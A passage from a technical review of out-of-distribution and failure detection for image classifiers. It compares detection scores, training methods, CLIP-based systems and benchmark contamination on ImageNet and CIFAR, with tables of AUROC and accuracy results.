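Some of the agreement also arises because the test leaves out every corrupted image that the network gets right, so a detector that flags all corruption is not penalised for false alarms on those images. The all-layer Mahalanobis score, for example, reaches 99.1% on errors under corruption with the transformer but only 54.9% on errors in clean images. It evidently detects the corruption, which at severity 5 often coincides with an error.

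With ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise, the two tests use almost the same images because the network misclassifies nearly all the noisy ones. Brightness is more informative because the network still classifies more than half of the images correctly. MSP ranks 13th at detecting the brightness change but 2nd at detecting errors, while the Mahalanobis score gains about one point. The results of the two tests are therefore likely to differ more under mild corruption, where most predictions are still correct.

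### Newer networks and training methods

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first posted in November 2025, repeated the FD-Shifts protocol with 22 scores, many of them more recent. It used a convolutional network and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. The convolutional network was trained in three ways, two of which teach the network to estimate its own confidence or to abstain. For each setting, the paper identified the group of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

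MSP is still among the best scores for flagging misclassified clean images, for both kinds of network and across the training methods. So is GEN, a kind of entropy computed from the softmax probabilities, and on the convolutional networks, so are learned confidence estimates. Other scores do better on novel classes. On the convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit do best when the new classes are similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features do best when they are dissimilar. On the transformer, the best scores are mostly those that measure how poorly the main feature directions reconstruct an image's features.

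The tests on novel classes excluded misclassified known images, so the maximum logit's place in those tests cannot result from ranking such images as safe. Yang and colleagues' explanation may therefore apply only to large problems such as ImageNet. The 2025 analysis used classifiers trained on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet and tested them on novel images from other datasets, but not on corrupted images. Its results support MSP's lead on ordinary errors but don't show whether the newer scores would beat it on blurred or noisy images.

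*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat the softmax baselines at failure detection. It cites a medical-imaging benchmark with distribution shift in which no score was best everywhere.

For ImageNet, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a transformer on a mix of clean known images and novel ones, counting as failures both the novel images and the known images the model misclassified. With near-OOD classes, MSP had the lowest AURC of all the single scores tested, at 241 (again multiplied by 1,000), compared with 300 for ViM and 356 for energy. With far-OOD classes, MSP came second, with an AURC of 98 compared with the best score's 93.

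They then tested a system that accepts a prediction only if both MSP and an OOD score pass their own thresholds. Adding the Mahalanobis score lowered the AURC from 241 to 226 on near-OOD classes and from 98 to 77 on far-OOD ones. These figures are optimistic because they use the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test images at each level of coverage. When Li, Sha and colleagues instead chose the thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 as the novel data, and tested on handwritten digits, the gain was small. The F1 score was 24.4% for MSP alone, 24.9% for ReAct alone and 26.0% for both together, while the best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%.

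## Methods that aim at both robustness and detection

Ideally, a system would label the blurred dog correctly and still flag the unknown animal. A post-hoc score can't improve the label, because it leaves the classifier unchanged, and most scores detect the unknown animal poorly once the known images include blurred or painted ones. Researchers have tried to do better by training the network differently, removing the effect of style from the score, combining several scores, or starting from a network with much broader training. Most of this work uses new-class detection, but the largest study of combined scores uses shift detection, where a high AUROC means the detector flags the blurred dog too.

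### Training on altered images

Data augmentation is a standard way to make a classifier robust. AugMix, for example, distorts a training image and blends the result with the original:

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·x_distorted,

where m is between 0 and 1. The blend keeps the original label and still looks fairly natural.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such training also improves detection, using a ResNet-50 and their full-spectrum test on ImageNet-1K. The gain depended heavily on the detection score. With SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored template for each known class, AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the comparison. With MSP, AugMix added only 2.35 points.

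The table gives full-spectrum AUROC in per cent, first for near-OOD and then for far-OOD images. Accuracy is measured on all known-class images, clean and shifted. StyleAugment changes the style of training images, DeepAugment distorts them with a second network, and PixMix mixes each one with another picture.

| Training | Accuracy | MSP | GradNorm | SHE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 54.4 | 60.8 / 72.3 | 62.7 / 83.5 | 61.2 / 83.0 |
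| AugMix | 57.5 | 63.1 / 74.6 | 67.1 / 81.3 | 69.7 / 83.1 |
| StyleAugment | 55.4 | 62.1 / 74.4 | 65.3 / 81.6 | 66.6 / 82.6 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 63.5 / 75.4 | 65.7 / 76.3 | 68.3 / 78.9 |
| PixMix | 57.3 | 62.5 / 73.5 | 61.1 / 70.0 | 65.0 / 77.0 |

Each ImageNet-1K figure comes from a single trained network, but the SHE result is unlikely to be luck. On the smaller ImageNet-200 test, SHE's near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.25 points across the three networks that Zhang and colleagues trained.

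MSP's gain from AugMix is less useful than it looks, because MSP still separates shifted known images from novel ones no better than chance. Removing the clean images from the weighted average, as before, leaves an AUROC of 50% for that comparison, up from 47% with standard training.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images lead the network to rely more on the object itself and less on patterns that happen to occur with its label. A novel image containing such a pattern would then look less familiar. SHE probably benefits more than MSP because it compares features directly, and training on distorted copies should keep those features stable.

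Augmentation has no clear benefit on far-OOD images. AugMix leaves SHE's performance unchanged and lowers GradNorm's by two points, while PixMix lowers GradNorm's by more than 13. Textures and other far-OOD images differ from ImageNet in style as well as content, so a network that has learned to ignore style may lose a useful clue. Augmentation can also reduce performance on smaller problems. On ImageNet-200 with clean known images, DeepAugment lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.4% to 85.0% and MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 81.4%.

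### Outlier exposure and its cost

Outlier exposure adds images from outside the known classes to the training set and penalises the network for being confident about them. The loss has two parts:

L = average of CE(f(x), y) over known images + α × average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers.

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The correct label is y, and u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is 4.15 if the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. The loss reaches its minimum of 2.30 if the network gives each class 10%.

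This method works well on small datasets when the known images are clean and the task is to detect new classes. Zhang and colleagues used 597 ImageNet classes as outliers for CIFAR-10. Near-OOD AUROC was 94.8%, compared with 88.0% for MSP on an ordinary classifier, and far-OOD AUROC was 96.0%, compared with 90.7%. On ImageNet-200, near-OOD AUROC rose by only 1.5 points and far-OOD AUROC fell by 1.1. They didn't try the method on ImageNet-1K, where it is hard to find outliers that don't overlap with the test images.

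In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues measured how this training affects robustness. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with the same 597 outlier classes and α = 0.5, and repeated the experiment three times. Detection improved on most of the six novel-class sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But accuracy fell by over 10% on shifted images of the known classes, which came from CIFAR-10-C (15 corruptions) and two collections of photographs from other sources, STL-10 (without its one unknown class) and CINIC-10.

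Low confidence alone wouldn't lower accuracy, because the correct class can still have the highest probability. The training must also have changed which class the network ranks first for some images. A plausible explanation is that some features of a blurred truck also occur in the outlier images, so the network has learned not to use them as evidence for any class.

Li, Lu and colleagues report that accuracy on clean images also fell significantly. Zhang and colleagues, whose code they adapted, used the same kind of network and the same outliers but measured a fall of only 0.4 points on clean CIFAR-10 (from 95.1% to 94.6%). The size of the loss evidently depends on details of the training, so the 10% is only one measurement and may not hold in other setups.

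Giving the network an extra class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

### Separating content from style

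*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposed a score, SEM, that is meant to respond to a new class but not to blur or a change of style. It rests on the assumption that an image's features combine two independent parts, content and style:

p(features) = p(content) × p(style).

Dividing by p(style) would then leave only the content. With a high score again meaning a suspicious image, this gives

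S_SEM(x) = −log p(content) = log p(style) − log p(features).

A detector can't observe content and style directly, so the method estimates the two terms on the right from different layers:

1. For p(features), it takes the output of a late layer, reduces it to fewer dimensions, and fits a Gaussian mixture (a sum of several bell-shaped distributions) to the training images.
2. For p(style), it takes the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first convolutional layer and fits another mixture to these. Earlier work had found that such statistics reflect an image's style more than its content.
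3. It subtracts the logarithm of p(features) from that of p(style).

Here is how this would work on four images, with made-up values:

| Image | log p(features) | log p(style) | S_SEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean dog | −10 | −4 | 6 |
| Blurred dog | −18 | −12 | 6 |
| Novel animal, ordinary photograph | −16 | −4 | 12 |
| Novel animal, line drawing | −20 | −20 | 0 |

The blurred dog looks stranger than the photograph of the novel animal when judged by its features alone. SEM corrects this because blur lowers both of its terms by 8, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effect.

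The method can fail when an image's style is very unusual, as in the line drawing. The late layer captures only part of the difference in style, so the subtraction removes too much and the drawing looks more familiar than the clean dog. Nothing in the method makes a change of style affect both estimates equally. A more robust classifier could increase the error, since its late features would change less with style. The independence assumption is also doubtful for real photographs. For example, ships usually appear against water and sky, so the colours typical of ship photographs partly indicate the class.

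An optional fine-tuning step aims to make the style estimate sharper. It creates images with an altered style, for example by blending pairs of training images, and adds a term to the classification loss:

L_style = sum of p(style) over altered images − sum of p(style) over real images.

Minimising this loss pulls the style statistics of real training images together and pushes those of the altered images away. Unlike outlier exposure, it doesn't train the classifier to make uncertain predictions on the extra images.

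The paper reports that SEM significantly outperformed existing detectors on its three full-spectrum tests. One test uses a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The detector should also accept house numbers and postal digits, but flag letters, clothes, textures and photographs. The energy score failed completely on this test, giving nearly all the images scores that looked in-distribution. In the CIFAR-10 test, the detector should accept the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C but flag corrupted CIFAR-100 images, so it can't succeed just by accepting or rejecting all corrupted images.

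These are small problems with small networks, none larger than a ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of about 40 methods doesn't include SEM, so SEM's value for ImageNet-sized problems remains unclear.

### Combining several detectors

Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined existing scores in order to detect all five kinds of shift in BROAD. For each image, they collect the scores of several detectors in a list s(x). They then fit a Gaussian mixture with ten components to the lists from clean ImageNet images, and rate a new image by how improbable its list is:

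S_ensemble(x) = −log p(s(x)).

A combination of scores can be improbable even if each score is ordinary. For example, if two scores have a correlation of 0.9 and follow a single Gaussian distribution, an image one standard deviation above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1, while an image one above average on one score and one below on the other has a squared distance of 20. The density also falls when a score is unusually low, so the ensemble can flag images that a single detector would rate as unusually typical of the training data.

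Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose the scores by avoiding pairs that were highly correlated on clean images and preferring those that were better at spotting classification errors. They fitted the mixture only to images that the network classified correctly, since misclassified ones tend to have unusual scores. The method needs no examples of shifted images.

The table shows AUROC (%) under shift detection for the vision transformer's ensemble and for the best of the 17 single scores on each kind of shift.

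| Shift | Best single score | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novel classes | 97.4 (Mahalanobis, last layer) | 95.0 |
| Adversarial attacks | 85.6 (Mahalanobis, all layers) | 82.7 |
| Synthetic images | 77.8 (DICE) | 78.5 |
| Corruptions | 95.6 (Mahalanobis, all layers) | 92.8 |
| Several known classes | 72.5 (DOCTOR, from the softmax) | 73.3 |
| Average of the five | 77.6 (Mahalanobis, last layer) | 84.4 |

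The ensemble is best on only two kinds of shift, each by less than a point. Its average is almost seven points higher because it has no very weak results, whereas the all-layer Mahalanobis score, for instance, falls to 26.1% on images with several known classes.

With ResNet-50, the gain is much smaller. The ensemble averages 73.9%, against 71.9% for SHE, a single score. The paper's text reports a gain of 4.04 points, but this is over ReAct, which scores lower than SHE in the paper's own results.

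The full ensembles are also slow, taking up to about 14 times as long as an ordinary run of the network. A version that uses five scores that are quick to compute adds only 19% to 25% to the running time and still averages 82.7% with the transformer. It was also the best of all at detecting errors, with both networks.

These results do not help a user who wants to tell an unknown animal from a blurred dog. The ensemble separates novel classes from clean images with an AUROC of 95.0%, and corruptions from clean images with an AUROC of 92.8%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, it would separate novel classes from corruptions with an AUROC of about 57%. The ensemble is good at flagging unusual images in general, but someone still has to find out why an image was flagged.

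### CLIP, DINOv2 and COOkeD

Networks trained on huge web collections have an advantage because they have learned features for many more things than the known classes. DINOv2's lead over an ordinary transformer in the full-spectrum test is consistent with this. DINOv2 also did better on ImageNet-OOD, but it still accepted many novel images. Li, Lu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of clean known images and found that a ResNet-50 also accepted 77% of the novel images with MSP and 80% with the maximum logit. The largest DINOv2 network accepted 56% with MSP and 45% with the maximum logit.

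Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, combined CLIP with an ordinary classifier. Their system averages the class probabilities from three sources:

- a standard classifier trained on the known classes;
- a "probe", which is a new last layer trained on CIFAR-100, ImageNet or whichever dataset defines the known classes, with CLIP's image features as input;
- "zero-shot" CLIP, which compares the picture with the class names and needs no training on the dataset.

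The detection score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. Averaging before computing the score preserves disagreement between the sources. If there are only two classes, and two sources give "dog" 95% and 90% while the third gives "cat" 90%, the average for "dog" is 65%. Averaging each source's top probability (its MSP score) would give 92% and hide the disagreement. In tests, averaging the MSP scores was consistently the worst option.

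The three sources respond differently to shifted images. The next table uses ImageNet-1K, with a ResNet-18 as the standard classifier and a mid-sized CLIP. The novel images come from NINCO, and every result uses MSP as the score. Each pair gives the result in per cent on clean known images, then on the full-spectrum set.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 69.2 / 48.8 | 77.7 / 63.9 |
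| CLIP, probe | 74.6 / 61.9 | 76.9 / 60.4 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.0 / 59.2 | 75.1 / 66.2 |
| All three (COOkeD) | 77.3 / 64.7 | 82.2 / 68.1 |

Zero-shot CLIP is the weakest detector on clean images but the strongest single detector on the full-spectrum set. More robust classification doesn't guarantee more robust detection. On the shifted images alone, the probe labels about 51% correctly, compared with 30% for the standard classifier, but it is worse at telling those images from novel classes, with an AUROC of about 46% compared with 52%.

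Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also compared COOkeD with established post-hoc scores in the full-spectrum tests. The table below gives the AUROC averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD results. The standard classifier is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200. SCALE, one of the scores in the table, is a feature-shaping score related to ASH.

| System | ImageNet-1K, AUROC | ImageNet-1K, accuracy | ImageNet-200, AUROC | ImageNet-200, accuracy |
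| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 66.6 | 54.4 | 60.2 | 43.9 |
| ASH | 73.6 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 43.9 |
| SCALE | 76.8 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 43.9 |
| COOkeD, mid-sized CLIP | 69.1 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| COOkeD, large CLIP | 75.4 | 74.3 | 80.1 | 88.1 |

On ImageNet-1K, SCALE is still slightly better at detecting new classes than COOkeD with the large CLIP, by 1.3 points of AUROC, and it does not use CLIP. But COOkeD's accuracy on known classes is 20 percentage points higher, which means about 19,000 more correct labels on the 95,000 known images in the test. For a user who needs correct labels, this matters far more than the difference in AUROC.

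COOkeD's lead is much larger on ImageNet-200, probably because of the mix of images in the test. The ImageNet-200 version keeps all 30,000 paintings, toys and cartoons from ImageNet-R but only a fifth of the other known images. About seven in ten of its known images therefore come from ImageNet-R, and the large CLIP network recognises those images very well.

### Has the network already seen the test?

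Networks with broad pre-training may have already seen the "novel" classes, and there is good evidence of this for ImageNet-21K. Li, Lu and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally also better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. The exceptions were the best transformers and one family of convolutional networks, which had much higher AUROC but almost the same accuracy. These networks had trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K, and ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K images. SSB-hard also comes from ImageNet-21K, so the near-OOD results of such networks deserve the same caution.

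CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, which probably include every kind of object in these test sets. For CLIP, a novel class is therefore one that is missing from the user's list of names. That definition is reasonable for an app that should identify only dog breeds, but tests based on it don't show how CLIP would handle an object absent from its training data.

Some detectors use this knowledge directly. Earlier work gave CLIP the names of the novel classes as extra options, which worked very well on CIFAR. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call this a possible unfair advantage, since a detector in real use wouldn't know the names. NegLabel instead picks words as unlike the known class names as possible. With the mid-sized CLIP, it raised the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 68.9% to 73.2%, compared with using the known names alone. But when the known and novel classes were both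 kinds of texture, it lowered the AUROC from 61.8% to 55.0%.

CLIP's results on less familiar images suggest that its performance depends heavily on its training data. On satellite photographs of 19 kinds of land use, zero-shot CLIP had an accuracy of 70%, compared with 99.8% for a ResNet-18 trained on such images. In detecting novel images that showed other kinds of land use, zero-shot CLIP had an AUROC of 72.5% and the ResNet-18 had 94.9%.

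Web collections contain many cartoons, sketches, badly compressed photographs and scenes with snow or fog, so CLIP and DINOv2 may also have been trained on images like much of ImageNet-R and some of ImageNet-C. Strong artificial noise is presumably rarer in these collections. Robustness to snow and fog is still useful because real cameras are used in both, but a good result on these sets isn't evidence of robustness to shifts in general. A corruption invented after the network was trained would be a better test.

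### Naming the kind of shift

A detector could report whether it has found blur or novelty, instead of using one score that must respond correctly to both. A system could then clean up a noisy image, discard a useless one, or save an image of an unknown object for retraining. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no single score can support such choices.

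An image's distance from the training data doesn't show how it differs from that data. For example, if the training images centre on (0, 0), images at (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally far away, though they differ from the training data in unrelated ways. Jaziri and colleagues also prove, more generally, that unless a score identifies each image almost uniquely, at least two other distributions of images give exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data. No threshold on that score can separate these distributions from the training data or from each other. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not whether blur and new classes behave this way in practice.

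Their method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from the training images. It adds noise to a test image at several strengths, lets the model clean up each version, and compares the noisy and cleaned images in several ways:

φ_σ,m(x) = d_m(x_σ, D_σ(x_σ)).

Here x_σ is the image with noise of strength σ, D_σ is the denoiser, and d_m is one of the measures of difference. These measures include the difference in pixel values, the similarity of local structure, the distance between features from a separate network, and changes in texture and frequency. With N noise strengths and M measures, each image gets N × M numbers instead of one score.

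Using several measures helps because each one misses some changes. In an experiment with a model trained on butterflies, the structural measure detected flipped and partly blacked-out images, while the feature distance followed a different trend during denoising for CIFAR images than for blacked-out ones.

Jaziri and colleagues tested whether these numbers can be used to tell which dataset an image comes from. With ImageNet as the training data, the shifted sets were ImageNet-C, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-A, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. A small network trained on labelled examples of each set identified the source 62% of the time using DISC, 34% using the combined outputs of all the ordinary detectors, and at most 23% using any one of those detectors. When the method had to group the images without labels, the corresponding figures were 48%, 23% and 23%.

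DISC has a much smaller advantage on CIFAR-10. The shifted sets were adversarial images, flipped images, images with a fifth of their pixels blacked out, butterflies and MNIST. With labelled examples, DISC reached 71%, but so did the ordinary detectors used together, compared with 53% for the best of them alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping several scores separate, which doesn't require a diffusion model.

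When used only to detect shifted images, DISC had an average AUROC of 74.0% on ImageNet, compared with 65.3% for the best ordinary score. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than the Mahalanobis score (82.6% against 84.2%). DISC is also slower than scores that need only one pass through a network, because it runs the denoiser at several noise strengths.

Each "kind of shift" in these tests is a single dataset, so the tests don't show whether a network can distinguish corruption from novelty in general. A network may recognise MNIST because the digits are white on black, without having learned anything about new classes. The version that uses labelled examples can only choose among shifts it has seen, so it would label a new type of corruption as one of those.

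## What makes a detection task hard

The same detector can perform much better on one set of novel classes than on another. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 95.7% for ASH on the far-OOD sets and 78.2% on the near-OOD sets. A 2026 revision of *Semantic or Covariate?* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 96.4% and 81.2% for SCALE, a score published in 2024, and 85% and 76% for MSP. SCALE makes about three quarters fewer ranking errors than MSP on far-OOD images, but only about a fifth fewer on near-OOD images.

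With CIFAR-10 as the known data, large pre-trained networks have almost closed this gap. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues found in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that a large vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 99.2%. But the transformer had trained on ImageNet-21K, which probably includes most of the kinds of objects in CIFAR-100.

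For ImageNet-1K, the split into near and far can't explain why some classes are hard, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how well detectors do on them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes that far-OOD images are easier to detect because they also look very different from the training data, and detectors mostly react to that. Testing this requires measuring the change in class separately from the change in appearance.

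### Measuring class and appearance separately

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. "African bush elephant" is formally a new label for a classifier that knows "African elephant", but hardly a new kind of object. Their Incremental Shift benchmark therefore sorts 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images by their distance from ImageNet-1K. It relies on the features that CLIP uses to match pictures with captions:

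1. They write captions that differ only in the object or only in the style, such as "a photo of a teapot", "a photo of a canoe" and "a sketch of a teapot".
2. They train a matrix that rotates CLIP's caption features so that one half responds to the object and the other half to the style.
3. They apply the same rotation to the features of pictures. In each half, they measure the distance from a test picture to its tenth-nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K.
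4. They divide each distance into eight levels, which gives 64 subsets.

The rotation separates object information from style information well but not completely. CLIP classifies 70.1% of ImageNet-1K images correctly with all its features, 67.5% with the object half and 7.3% with the style half. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the style half still contains some information about the object.

Because ImageNet-21K has few drastic changes of style, Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, from realistic photographs to paper cut-outs, with 5,000 images in each of the 64 subsets. They tested eight scores with a ResNet-50, treating every benchmark image as OOD and clean ImageNet-1K images as in-distribution.

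The table shows how many points the AUROC gains or loses, on average, for each additional level of shift.

| Score | Real images, class | Real images, appearance | Generated images, class | Generated images, appearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
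| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

On real images, MSP's AUROC rises by about 39 points from the first level of semantic shift to the eighth. Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the main influence on most scores. But the levels on the two axes have no common unit, so the slopes don't show which kind of shift matters more in general. On the generated images, which vary more in style, the Mahalanobis score changes as much with appearance as with class.

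For seven of the eight scores, a change of appearance makes novel classes in the real images slightly harder to detect. The way the images are divided into subsets probably does not explain this. ImageNet-21K has almost no pictures that combine a familiar class with a very unusual appearance, so the averages for the most unusual-looking images leave out the hardest classes. The AUROC falls for these images even though this omission should raise it.

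Among the generated images, a change of appearance makes detection easier for five of the eight scores. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style interferes with the features that reveal a new class, while a drastic one, such as a paper cut-out, is enough by itself to make the image look unfamiliar. If they are right, mild blur could make an unknown animal harder to detect, but turning its picture into a paper cut-out would make it easier.

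GradNorm did much worse on the generated images. Long and colleagues point out that a generated picture usually shows a single object, which tends to make one class score clearly higher than the others and so leads GradNorm to treat the picture as in-distribution. The number of objects in a picture can therefore also affect how hard detection is.

All the known-class images in this benchmark are clean, so it can't test whether a detector would flag a blurred photo of a known class, such as a dog. That may be why its results look more favourable than those of the distance-matched test on ImageNet-OOD, where newer scores were better at detecting paintings of known classes than at detecting new classes.

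### Test images made to order

Mukhoti and colleagues generate one set of images that look similar to the training images but have a different meaning, and another set that look different but keep the same meaning.

They measure visual difference by comparing two images' features at several layers of a separate network. For meaning, they use the disagreement between several classifiers:

I(x) = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

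where H is the entropy of the class probabilities. If one network is certain that an image shows a dog and another is certain that it shows a cat, their average prediction is 50% for each. Its entropy is 0.69 and the entropy of each separate prediction is 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both networks say 50% dog and 50% cat, the disagreement is 0, because they agree that the image is ambiguous.

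To make the visually similar set, Mukhoti and colleagues train an image generator to produce images that look similar to the training data while increasing the disagreement. They keep only images with moderate disagreement. For the visually different set, a second generator alters training images to look as different as possible while keeping the disagreement low.

The table gives MSP's AUROC in per cent for novel images from three sources. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

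| Classifier and known data | House numbers | Other CIFAR | Generated, visually similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 86.8 | 79.1 |
| Large transformer, CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 56.7 |
| Large transformer, CIFAR-100 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 80.2 |

The generated images are the hardest to detect in every row. On ImageNet, the large transformer's AUROC falls from 90.7% on ImageNet-O to 82.7% on the generated images. For CIFAR-10, the generated images are slightly closer to the training data than CIFAR-100 and much closer than house numbers, by a standard measure of visual similarity. Of these three sets, those closer to the training data are harder to detect.

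It is less clear that these images show new classes. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that the ImageNet ones are unrecognisable because they contain patches of known classes in an odd order. A person might call such a picture a scrambled dog, or have no name for it. These images fairly test whether a detector notices that familiar parts don't form a familiar object, but a real unknown animal has a coherent shape.

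Mukhoti and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, but didn't test detectors on the visually different set. The large transformer's calibration error was 2.4% on ordinary ImageNet images, 9.4% on average on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and 22.8% on the generated images, on which it was overconfident. Part of the error on the generated images comes from how they made those images, since low disagreement favours pictures that classifiers are confident about. Calibration also doesn't determine how well a score ranks images, since raising every confidence by ten points would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

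### Known objects in novel-class test sets

A detector can also get a low AUROC because some test images are wrongly labeled as OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common novel-class test sets for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from a known class, even in the background. By this standard, 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of plant, animal and fungus photographs, were not OOD.

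Some out-of-distribution labels overlap with known classes, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet-1K. Other images happen to include a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra whose stripes illustrate the texture "striped".

These errors can penalise the better classifier. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a pole, a known class, and was confident enough for MSP to accept the image. A ResNet-50 didn't recognise the pole and had low confidence. The transformer's acceptance counted as a mistake and the ResNet-50's rejection as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from Species, the share of OOD images that the transformer wrongly accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and 33.2 with the Mahalanobis score, at thresholds that accepted 95% of known images.

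A simple calculation shows how much this can affect the AUROC. Suppose a share p of the supposedly novel images really show known classes, and a detector scores them just like ordinary known images. It then ranks only half of the pairs containing them as the test requires. Even if it handles all the other images perfectly, its AUROC is

1 − p/2.

The next table compares this value with SCALE's results in the 2026 revision of *Semantic or Covariate?*, where SCALE was the best of ten scores on all five sets. (Textures has two contamination figures because some researchers leave out four of its classes.)

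| Test set | Images with known objects | 1 − p/2 | SCALE's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79% | 77.2% |
| NINCO | none | 100% | 85.2% |
| Textures | 20–26% | 87–90% | 97.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% | 93.8% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 99% | 97.9% |

On SSB-hard, SCALE is only two points below this value, so contamination could in principle account for most of its apparent weakness there. The Textures result gives reason to doubt this. SCALE's AUROC on Textures is higher than 1 − p/2, so it must rate many of the pictures with known objects as likely out-of-distribution. These pictures can be unusual, such as a close-up of a zebra's stripes. If SCALE rates the known objects in SSB-hard the same way, the truly new classes in that set must be hard to detect.

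NINCO gives cleaner evidence that some new classes are hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues built it from 64 classes, more than half of them from Species, and checked every image themselves. To help them remember the thousand known classes, they displayed a classifier's five best guesses next to each picture. They left out any doubtful case. For example, they excluded photographs of the Sumatran orangutan because one name for the known class is "orangutan".

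In the NINCO evaluation, the best detector was the Mahalanobis score with a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images of known classes, it also accepted 98% of images of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often mistake for sea lions, and 91% of images of cat-faced spiders. People also find these animals hard to identify. But the detector accepted 84% of donut images too, confusing donuts with bagels, which most people can tell apart.

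Detectors can also miss images that look very different from the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white rectangles, and counted a detector as failing if it accepted more than 10% of a set. ViM and the Mahalanobis score each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K, both accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none, possibly because a blank image activates few features and so stays close to the training average. A covered or broken camera could produce such images.

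### Differences that the training labels leave out

A class such as fur seals can be hard to detect even when the pictures contain enough information to identify it. A transformer trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, which include "fur seal", named 92% of the fur seals correctly and mistook only 6% for sea lions. Long and colleagues argue in *Semantic or Covariate?* that the training labels can make some new classes impossible to detect.

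Let μ_i be the average feature vector of known class i. Long and colleagues define the semantic space as all the directions that can be built from differences between these averages:

S = span{μ_1 − μ_2, μ_2 − μ_3, …, μ_(k−1) − μ_k}.

With k classes, the subspace S has at most k − 1 dimensions, and a classifier trained on those classes provably ignores every direction outside S. If a new class has the same average as a known class within S, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both, so no score based on those outputs can separate them.

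The proof holds only if every class, including the new one, follows a normal distribution with independent features of equal variance. The classifier must be linear and the known classes linearly separable. The classifier's average predicted probability must be the same for every class throughout training. Each weight must also have the same sign as the relationship between its feature and the predicted probability, unless one of the two is zero.

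The condition on variance matters. Suppose two classes differ only in their first feature, but random variation in the first and second features has a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier then subtracts 0.8 times the second feature from the first to cancel some of the noise, so a shift in the second feature changes the output even though that feature lies outside S.

We can apply the theorem to the classifier from the beginning of this report, which knows only dogs and vehicles and is shown a cat. With two classes, S is the line from the average vehicle to the average dog. If cats differ from dogs only in directions at right angles to this line, we can't use the classifier's outputs to tell them apart.

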